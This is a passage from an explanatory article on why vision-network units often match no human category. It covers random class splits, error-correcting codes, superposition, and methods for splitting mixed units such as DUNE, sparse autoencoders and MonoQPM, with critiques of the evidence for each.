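Networks that separated these smaller groups better also did better on new images. The researchers trained more than 500 networks, varying eight settings such as depth and learning rate. Most of the networks classified nearly all their training images correctly. The researchers ranked the networks by subclass score and by accuracy on test images, then compared the two rankings with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. For the networks trained on the 20 groups, the coefficient was 0.71 when the subclass score used the 30 best units for each class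 and 0.69 when it used only the best one. It was 0.47 for the best of several rival measures based on how sensitive a network is to changes in its weights.

This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that such units cause the better accuracy. It is based on VGG and ResNet networks and real photographs, though only 32 pixels wide. The nearest result on ImageNet concerns whole layers. Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer cite work by Huh, Agrawal and Efros, who trained networks on broader groups of ImageNet classes and found that the networks' outputs also distinguished the classes within each group.

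### Why units specialise in different patterns

Researchers at the same university built data whose structure they knew exactly to find out how this specialisation arises. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) describes the first experiments, and *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) presents a further analysis.

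Each artificial "image" was a list of 500 numbers containing one of 30 patterns, with random noise added to every entry. Each pattern had five entries set to one, and each of the two classes had 15 patterns. The network had a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and its only training labels were the two classes.

At each unit, the formula favoured a higher output for one class and a lower output for the other. Within the first class, the unit's weighted sum rose for the patterns that already activated the unit most and fell for those that activated it least, even though a higher output would have helped those too. Some units separated patterns of the same class more strongly than they separated the two classes. The researchers call this behaviour "winner-take-most".

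They explain it as follows:

1. Noise makes some examples look more like the other class. At first they have little influence, because most of the loss comes from ordinary examples.
2. After about six passes through the data, the network classifies most ordinary examples correctly, and the difficult ones account for most of the remaining loss. Their gradients often oppose those of the ordinary examples.
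3. ReLU removes every example that doesn't activate the unit. A pattern that activates it often still has many examples in the unit's gradient and withstands the opposing push. A pattern that activates it rarely has few, so its weighted sum falls and even more of its examples drop out.
4. Other units have different random starting weights and favour different patterns, so the layer as a whole still covers them all.

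If the explanation is right, the effect should require ReLU, several hidden units and enough noise. Carbonnelle removed these conditions one at a time. Each time, the effect disappeared and accuracy on new examples fell from 96.1% to between 80% and 84%.

Under this account, the patterns that a unit responds to depend partly on its random starting weights. A unit might respond to six of the fifteen patterns in a class only because those six activated it slightly more at the start of training. In that case, there would be no theme that unites them.

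But depth may make units easier to describe. With five hidden layers instead of one, some units separated one pattern from all the others. Dropout, which randomly sets some of a layer's inputs to zero, might also matter. When Carbonnelle cut the training set to a tenth of its size, zeroing half of each example's inputs this way strengthened the specialisation and raised accuracy from 81% to 89%. AlexNet does the same to the inputs of fc7, so dropout may affect its units similarly, though nobody has tested this.

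The effect also appeared on MNIST when digits 0 to 4 shared one label and digits 5 to 9 shared the other. Peiffer and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the effect only in simple networks with simple data. They relate it to results from larger networks, but those results don't show that it occurs in those networks.

### Twenty arbitrary splits can identify 1,000 classes

Units with arbitrary groups are useful because the next layer receives all their outputs together. Two units are enough for the four classes in the earlier example:

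| Class | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Whippet | On | On |
| Canoe | On | Off |
| Bell | Off | On |
| Goldfinch | Off | Off |

Neither unit has a theme, but every class has its own pattern.

For ImageNet, suppose that each unit splits the 1,000 classes by a coin toss for each class. The classes form 499,500 pairs. One unit leaves about half of the pairs on the same side, two units leave a quarter, and n units leave 499,500 / 2ⁿ on average:

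| Units | Pairs of classes with the same pattern |
|---|---|
| 10 | 488 |
| 20 | 0.48 |
| 30 | 0.0005 |

If each unit splits 1,000 classes into two groups at random, there is about a 62% chance that 20 units give every class its own pattern, and with 30 units it is almost certain. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026) shows that 2log₂K + log₂(1/δ) random splits are enough to separate K classes with a probability of at least 1 − δ, provided that the layer below can support them. For 1,000 classes and a probability of 99%, that is 27 units, compared with the minimum of ten that any method needs.

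A person who studied one of these units alone would find no matching category, because its positive classes would include about half of ImageNet's animals (199 of 398) and half of its artefacts (261 of 522), and its negative classes would include the rest. The class can be identified only from the combination of units.

A layer as wide as fc7 would have far more units than it needs to tell the classes apart, and the extra units would let the network tolerate errors. If each of the 4,096 units split the classes at random, two classes would differ in 2,048 units on average, and even the most similar pair would probably differ in about 1,900. A network that chose the class with the nearest pattern could tolerate errors in more than 900 units. If each class had four dedicated units instead, two classes would differ in only eight, and correction would be guaranteed for only three errors. This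 argument does not depend on superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has units, because fc7 has four times as many units as there are classes.

Engineers have long used this idea on purpose. *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* describes a system that recognises ten digits with 15 classifiers, each of which splits the digits into two groups. Any two digits differ in at least seven of the 15 answers, so the system can correct any three mistakes. The paper also predicts that splits chosen for their meaning will do worse, because the classes will differ in too few answers.

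Trained networks seem to identify classes by patterns of activity across units. *Exploring layerwise decision making in DNNs* (2022) summarises earlier work on fully connected ReLU networks that recorded which units in a layer were on for each training example. In early layers almost every example had its own pattern, while in deeper layers most examples of a class shared one. In *Latent Point Collapse on a Low Dimensional Embedding* (2023), an added term in the loss made each unit in the last hidden layer take roughly one of two values, and every class had its own combination of values. Neither result shows that the way each unit divided the classes was arbitrary.

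Hoffer and colleagues came closer to testing that on ImageNet. They set the output layer's weights before training and kept them fixed. One of their schemes gives each hidden unit a weight of +1 for some classes and −1 for the rest, without regard to what the classes are. By the formula above, this gives the units arbitrary groups of classes to separate. ResNet-50 reached 75.3% accuracy with both fixed and learned weights, and a DenseNet reached 76.0% with fixed weights and 76.2% with learned ones. The layers below were evidently flexible enough to work with weights unrelated to the classes' meaning. But these accuracy figures don't show what any single unit responded to.

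*Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) later reported less favourable results. A smaller ResNet-18 did worse on ImageNet with every kind of fixed weights than with learned ones. On the first 512 classes, the best fixed weights gave each class its own hidden unit. So networks can work with arbitrary splits, but may not perform best with them.

### Why real splits are unlikely to be random

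The calculation assumes that a unit gives the same output for every image of a class, but real units don't. In the networks that Park and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, the class of a photograph predicted an on-off unit's output about 85% of the time. If each of 20 units were wrong 15% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 would be right for only 4% of images. Adding units easily overcomes this limit, since 75 units would keep the error rate below 1% under the same assumptions. But real units share inputs and tend to make mistakes on the same images, so a network would need more than 75.

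A more serious limit is that a unit can't produce every split. An fc7 unit can separate two groups perfectly only if some weighted sum of fc6 outputs is higher for every image in one group than for every image in the other. Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, calculated how many classes can be split at random into two groups that meet this condition. For a layer of 4,096 units, the limit would be 8,192 classes if all images of a class produced identical outputs, but only about eight if the outputs for each class's 1,000 or so images were scattered without any order.

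AlexNet's last layers are between these extremes. For ImageNet classes, Cohen and colleagues measured a capacity roughly ten times that of scattered images, which would allow arbitrary splits of about 80 classes in a layer of this size. So an fc7 unit probably can't follow an arbitrary split of all 1,000 classes without errors, but it could follow one imperfectly and still be useful.

The splits that a unit can make easily tend to keep similar classes together. Each class can be represented as an arrow whose direction is the average output of the layer below. Papageorgiou and colleagues use the fact that a unit with random weights and a threshold of zero puts two arrows on opposite sides of its boundary with a probability equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. If the arrows for spaniels and canoes are at right angles, and those for two breeds of spaniel are 18 degrees apart,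 a random unit separates spaniels from canoes half of the time, as a coin toss would, but separates the two breeds only one time in ten. To be 99% sure that at least one unit separates the classes, you need seven random units for spaniels and canoes, and 44 for the two breeds.

Splits that keep similar classes together also work better on new images. In *The Role of Codeword-to-Class Assignments in Error-Correcting Codes*, Evron, Onn and colleagues (2023) took a fixed table of ten on-off patterns for eight two-way classifiers and tried all 3.6 million ways of assigning the patterns to ten classes, so only the grouping of the classes changed. On MNIST, accuracy ranged from about 77% for the worst assignment to 88.5% for the best. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged about 32.5% when similar classes had similar patterns and 25.5% when dissimilar classes did.

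These were linear classifiers working directly on pixels, which is why the CIFAR-10 figures are so low. The advantage also appeared in most tests on datasets with 1,000 to 104,000 classes, again with linear classifiers. Evron and colleagues expect deep networks to benefit too, but did not test them. For the ten-class image datasets, they measured similarity by how often a classifier confused two classes, so the result favours groups that look alike. Many such groups match familiar categories, because most birds look more like other birds than like trucks, but some don't, and the butterflies, sailboats and mountains of the "wings" unit may be one of these.

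Keeping similar classes together can't be the whole strategy, because the network also has to tell them apart. Suppose it is unsure whether a photograph shows a whippet or a greyhound, and has ruled out everything else. For a photograph of a whippet, the formula for the change in loss then reduces to

probability of greyhound × (weight for greyhound − weight for whippet)

A perfect dog unit with equal weights for two breeds adds nothing to the difference between their scores, so it can't help the network tell them apart. Only a unit that responds differently to the two breeds can reduce the loss from confusing them, perhaps by responding to an ear shape or coat type. If that unit also responds to handbags with a similar outline, the extra response may add little to the loss, because other units already separate dogs from artefacts.

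## Splitting a mixed unit into parts with one meaning each

Some units respond strongly to several kinds of image that seem unrelated, such as a dog's ears and handbags. Researchers call these units polysemantic, or mixed. They can help a network, but people struggle to say what they detect. Several recent methods try to split mixed units into parts that each respond to one thing. If the methods work, many of the units that match no category may each respond to several things that people can name.

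### Three features in two units

One explanation for mixed units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping directions. A feature here is any property of an image that the network represents. Suppose that two units have to represent fur, wheels and feathers, with directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
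|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Feathers | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. (Some outputs are negative because the example leaves out the ReLU.) But the features can still be recovered. To detect wheels, we can multiply the two outputs by the numbers in the "wheels" row and add the results, which gives 1 for wheels and −0.5 for fur or feathers. A ReLU then turns the −0.5 into zero.

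The scheme works only if the features rarely appear together. An image with fur and wheels gives a reading of 0.5 for each feature, half the usual strength. An image with all three features gives zero in both units, like an image with none.

If superposition explains why a unit matches no category, the unit's output should be a sum of parts with one meaning each, and finding the right directions or tracing the right inputs should recover them. If the unit instead splits the classes at random, there is no reason to expect a few such parts.

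### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, describe a method that traces the inputs. It assumes that when two different things activate the same unit, they do so through different units in the layer below. For each unit, the method takes these steps:

1. Run many images through the network and collect the image regions that activate the unit most. The main experiment used 400,000 regions, roughly 16% of those sampled, so the collection covers more than the extreme responses.
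2. For each region, multiply every output of the layer below by the unit's weight for it. These products are the contributions, and together with the bias they add up to the unit's weighted sum. Scale each list of contributions to the same length, so that only its pattern matters.
3. Group similar lists with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that looks for dense groups, chooses their number itself and leaves ambiguous cases out.
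4. Create one subunit per group. If an input contributes much more to some groups than to the others, give its weight to those groups' subunits. Otherwise, divide the weight equally among all the subunits. Divide the bias among them too.
5. Add up the subunits' outputs to get the original output.

In an invented example, a unit responds to dogs and violins. Its inputs detect fur, strings and edges, and each is either zero or one. Both dogs and violins have edges.

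| | Fur weight | Strings weight | Edges weight | Bias | Output for a dog | Output for a violin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| First subunit | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Second subunit | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Bağcı and colleagues measured purity in several ways. Their coherence score measures how similar the network's own codes are for the 100 images that activate a unit most, with 100 meaning identical. Another score uses Oikarinen and Weng's test, which correlates a unit's predicted outputs with its real ones across strong and weak responses, but allows only one concept per unit.

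| Network | Coherence, units | Coherence, subunits | Correlation, units | Correlation, subunits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | 36.2 | 64.9 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 84.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 36.4 | 71.1 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 85.1% |
| SigLIP2-B/16 | 35.0 | 68.0 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 78.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | 9.9 | 32.7 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 86.7% |

The first three networks are vision transformers, and their subunits were much purer than their units. In ConvNeXtV2, the only convolutional network tested, coherence rose but the correlation hardly changed. Even a correlation of 0.43 is modest, so one concept still leaves most of a typical subunit's behaviour unexplained.

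Splitting a unit does not change accuracy, because the subunits add up to the original unit. Any division of the weights would preserve accuracy, including a random one, so unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the parts are real. In DINOv2, a random division left purity about the same as in the original units, with a coherence of 35.7 and a correlation of 0.13, so having more units does not by itself explain the gain in purity.

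Bağcı and colleagues tested whether the subunits affect a network's output, using LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images in words. They asked the model whether an image contained a given object, such as a cake, found the subunits that pushed its answer most towards "yes", and set them to zero. At one setting, this removed the object from 54% of the descriptions that had mentioned it, while 67% of the other objects remained. When they changed whole units strongly enough to remove the object about as often, only 41% of the other objects remained. Part of a unit's input can therefore carry information about a cake while the rest carries information about something else.

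The method needs only a layer's weights and inputs, so it could be applied to AlexNet's fc6 and fc7, but Bağcı and colleagues did not test that network. The fc6 unit that responds to turtles, divers, bells and trucks would be a good unit to test. Separate groups of contributions for these objects would suggest that the unit mixes several meanings, while a single group would suggest that the objects excite it through the same inputs, perhaps ones that detect round outlines.

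### Sparse autoencoders find directions instead

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to reconstruct the outputs of one layer. Its first half, the encoder, converts the outputs into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The second half, the decoder, has one direction for each number. It multiplies each direction by its number and adds the results to reconstruct the layer's outputs. Training favours accurate reconstructions that use few nonzero numbers.

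The directions need not line up with units. In the example with fur, wheels and feathers, a successful autoencoder would find three directions, and only the one for fur would line up with a unit. For DINOv2, Bağcı and colleagues trained autoencoders that turned 768 outputs into 6,144 numbers. In most versions, the target was about 20 nonzero numbers at a time.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compared autoencoders of different sizes with a layer's original units. Larger autoencoders yielded more elements with a single meaning. Bağcı and colleagues compared several kinds of autoencoder with their own method on DINOv2. For each method, the table shows how much of the variation in the layer's outputs it reproduced, the network's accuracy with the reconstructed outputs, and how similar the directions were across repeated training runs on the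 same data.

| | Coherence | Correlation with one concept | Variation reproduced | Accuracy | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 36.2 | 0.10 | 100% | 84.3% | – |
| Standard autoencoder | 19.3 | 0.11 | 48% | 77.6% | 13% |
| JumpReLU | 22.6 | 0.08 | over 99.9% | 84.3% | 13% |
| BatchTopK | 50.6 | 0.30 | 89% | 82.1% | 59% |
| Archetypal | 51.6 | 0.33 | 85% | 81.3% | 87% |
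| Matching Pursuit | 56.9 | 0.32 | 90% | 82.9% | 78% |
| DUNE | 64.9 | 0.34 | 100% | 84.3% | 92% |

The better autoencoders did about three times as well as the original units on the correlation measure, but they failed to reproduce 10% to 15% of the variation and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3 points. JumpReLU reproduced nearly all of the variation, but its directions were no purer than the original units. The developers of a rival method produced these figures, although they tried at least nine settings for each kind of autoencoder.

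A large reconstruction error does not always hurt the classifier. In the ViT-B/16 network, an Archetypal autoencoder missed 20% of the variation but lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. It also had the highest correlation in that comparison, 0.45 against 0.43 for the subunits, although its score varied a lot between runs. The missing variation may be unimportant for naming objects, but we can't tell from the error alone what that variation represents.

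The differences between runs are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to say what a network represents. If two autoencoders trained on the same outputs find different directions, the directions depend partly on the autoencoder's random starting weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists this instability among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that never activate, duplicates, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a general feature breaks up into narrower ones. In absorption, a narrow feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. For example, an "animal" feature might not activate for dogs because a "dog" feature activates instead. An autoencoder with both problems would be a poor guide to whether a network represents broad categories.

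### Does mixing increase with depth?

Before splitting units, it would help to know which ones are mixed. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, proposed a score for this. For each convolutional unit in the last two blocks of a ResNet-50, they collected the 50 image patches that activated it most, converted them into codes with CLIP and divided the codes into two to five clusters. They then measured three things:

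- S: how well separated the clusters are.
- Q: how closely the clusters match the photographs' class labels.
- D: how clearly each cluster's best name, from a list of 1,602 phrases, beats its second-best name.

The Polysemanticity Index is the product of three scores. Each score is compared with scores from randomised data and rescaled so that 0.5 means chance and values near 1 mean far above chance. A unit at chance on all three therefore has an index of 0.5³, or 0.125.

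Units in the last block, layer4, scored higher than those in the block before, layer3. The median in layer4 was above the score of three quarters of the units in layer3. The index also separated real units from randomised data almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.987 for layer4, where 0.5 would mean no separation. (One sentence in the paper gives this figure as 0.599, which disagrees with its own table and introduction.)

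The comparison for S is flawed, however, because Gupta and Kumar produced the randomised data by rotating all the codes for a unit together. Rotation preserves distances, and therefore any clusters, so the score should stay about the same. This makes the reported area of 1.000 for S hard to explain. Q and D have more suitable baselines, and their areas in layer4 were 0.934 and 0.874.

The index may rise with depth because the parts of later units are easier to name, not because those units are more mixed. It is high only if the clusters match classes and have clear names, so a layer3 unit that mixed two nameless textures would get a low score. The researchers describe the top units in layer3 as responding to textures such as fur and lattices, and those in layer4 as responding to things like dog faces and car wheels.

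Gupta and Kumar also pasted new patches over the most activating spot in a photograph, for ten high-scoring units. A patch from the same cluster as the original spot raised the output by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range. Patches from the unit's other cluster or from an unrelated unit lowered it. They regard this as proof that the clusters cause the unit's activity. But a unit that responds to two things should respond well to either, so the drop for the other cluster is surprising. The pasted patch may not have fit its surroundings, in which case the experiment shows that context matters but does not confirm that the unit has two separate triggers.

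The ranking of units is also unstable. Using 40 patches instead of 50 gave a ranking that correlated only 0.42 with the original, and D values computed with a different text encoder correlated only 0.21 with the original values.

### Larger networks have purer units and more mixed ones

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied how purity changes as networks grow. They ran the same images through pairs of independently trained networks and matched two units if each was the other's most correlated unit in the opposite network. They call these recurring units "Rosetta Neurons". In vision, they compared image classifiers and similar networks with image generators, using models with up to about 5 billion parameters.

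The number of recurring units grew as the total number of units raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with 15 times as many units therefore has roughly four to seven times as many recurring units, and their share of the total falls by more than half. Untrained networks had hardly any matches and showed no such trend.

To measure purity, Dravid and colleagues showed a language model the 20 images that most activated each unit and asked whether the images shared a single visual theme. In OpenCLIP, a family of networks trained on pictures and captions, larger networks had a higher share of single-theme units among the recurring units but a lower share among the rest, which were the majority.

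Superposition offers an explanation. Dravid and colleagues assume that the feature of rank r has an importance proportional to 1/r^β, where β is greater than 1. A network's capacity for giving features clean units is limited and grows in proportion to its number of units, N. If training uses this capacity where it lowers the error most, the number of cleanly represented features grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than N. The exponents they observed correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2. As N grows, features that are already clean become cleaner. The rest share units in combinations that differ between networks, so those units have no match.

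The theory fits the observations, but Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how training works. The purity measure can also make a unit look purer than it is, because it uses only the 20 images that activate the unit most. This matters less when comparing the two groups, because the same test applies to both.

### Mixed units without superposition

Superposition can't fully explain mixed units. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) found them in QPM, a classifier designed to prevent superposition in its last hidden layer. QPM links each class to at most five units in that layer, and the class's score is the unweighted sum of their outputs. No class can be read from a complicated mixture of units, but each unit has to contribute to many classes, about 100 on average on ImageNet.

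MonoQPM splits each of these units in four steps:

1. Take the training images that belong to the unit's classes and that the network classifies correctly. For every unit in the earlier layers, record the share of positions in its map where the output is above zero.
2. Compress these records into a single number per image, using PCA and then linear discriminant analysis, which finds the direction that best separates the classes.
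3. Fit these numbers with different quantities of bell curves. Choose the quantity with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra curves. Each curve is a "concept".
4. Assign each class to the concepts in which enough of its images fall.

The researchers then adjust the network's scores. If a photograph's highest-scoring class belongs to one of a unit's concepts, the unit no longer raises the scores of classes that belong only to the unit's other concepts. The highest-scoring class stays the same.

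The test used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen probability. A better classifier needs smaller sets to reach the same probability. On ImageNet, with the probability set to 88%, MonoQPM's sets were 66% as large as those of the original classifier. It found an average of 4.9 concepts per unit. On a mixture of 200 bird species and 196 car models, it separated birds from cars perfectly in every unit used for both.

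The perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because step 2 uses the class labels to choose a direction that separates birds from cars, and the earlier layers surely contain enough information to do so. The smaller sets are stronger evidence, but they could also come from splitting a unit that has a single meaning. Suppose a unit responds to red things. If the network assigns nearly all its probability to "cardinal" for a photograph, red cars should gain nothing from that unit. Splitting "red" into red birds and red cars would then make the sets smaller, although "red" is one property. On ImageNet, MonoQPM reduced the error measure that reflects set size from 20.5 to 16.5, but a much simpler baseline, which groups similar classes without examining the unit's activity, also reduced it to 17.0.

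### One pattern without a name, or several things?

Some unaligned units may need no splitting, because they respond to one coherent pattern that people have no word for. Norrenbrock and colleagues make this point about units that serve 100 classes, since people would struggle to name anything that 100 classes share. Conversely, they warn that a person might call a unit that responds to black and brown things a detector of "dark", while the network may treat the two colours as unrelated. They test whether the network predicts better after the split, but a split can improve predictions even when the unit has a single meaning, as the example of red things shows.

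Clustering alone can't show that a unit responds to several separate things, because it can also divide a single, continuously varying feature into neat groups. If a unit responds to curved outlines and its images are spread evenly from slightly to strongly curved, splitting the range in the middle gives two groups with no gap between them. The average silhouette, which Gupta and Kumar used for S, would still be about 0.63, where 1 is the maximum and 0 means that images are typically no closer to their own group than to the other. Fitting bell curves has a similar problem, since several curves fit a flat distribution better than one. HDBSCAN is safer because it relies on gaps between groups, but a gap may come from the choice of photographs in the dataset. ImageNet has butterflies and sailboats but little that looks halfway between them, so a unit that responds to wing-like outlines could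 seem to respond to two separate things.

Tracing a unit's inputs helps with the wing-like outlines, because butterflies and sailboats should produce similar contributions if both activate the unit through the same outline detectors. But separate inputs don't prove that a unit is mixed. A unit that responds to all birds and nothing else could work by adding up the outputs of earlier units for ducks, hawks and owls. DUNE might split it into three parts, although "bird" describes it better than any of them. A useful control would be to run DUNE on units that clearly match a category and count how often it splits them.

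Testing a unit on images that were not used to define the groups would give stronger evidence. If the unit responds to one unnamed pattern, such as the wing-like outline, it should also respond to new kinds of object that share the pattern, such as a folded napkin. People who have studied examples should be able to predict those responses, even if they can't describe the pattern. If the unit responds to several separate things, knowing how it responds to butterflies would not help them predict its response to sailboats.

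Artificial images could fill the gaps in the data. A researcher could gradually change a butterfly into a sailboat, keeping the outline wing-like, and record the unit's output at each stage. A steady output would suggest that the unit responds to a single pattern, while a dip in the middle would suggest separate triggers, provided that the intermediate images look natural enough for the network to process them normally. Comparing independently trained networks would provide another check. If Dravid and colleagues are right, arbitrary mixtures should differ from one network to the next, so a unit that matches no category but recurs in several networks is a good candidate for detecting a pattern that people have not named.
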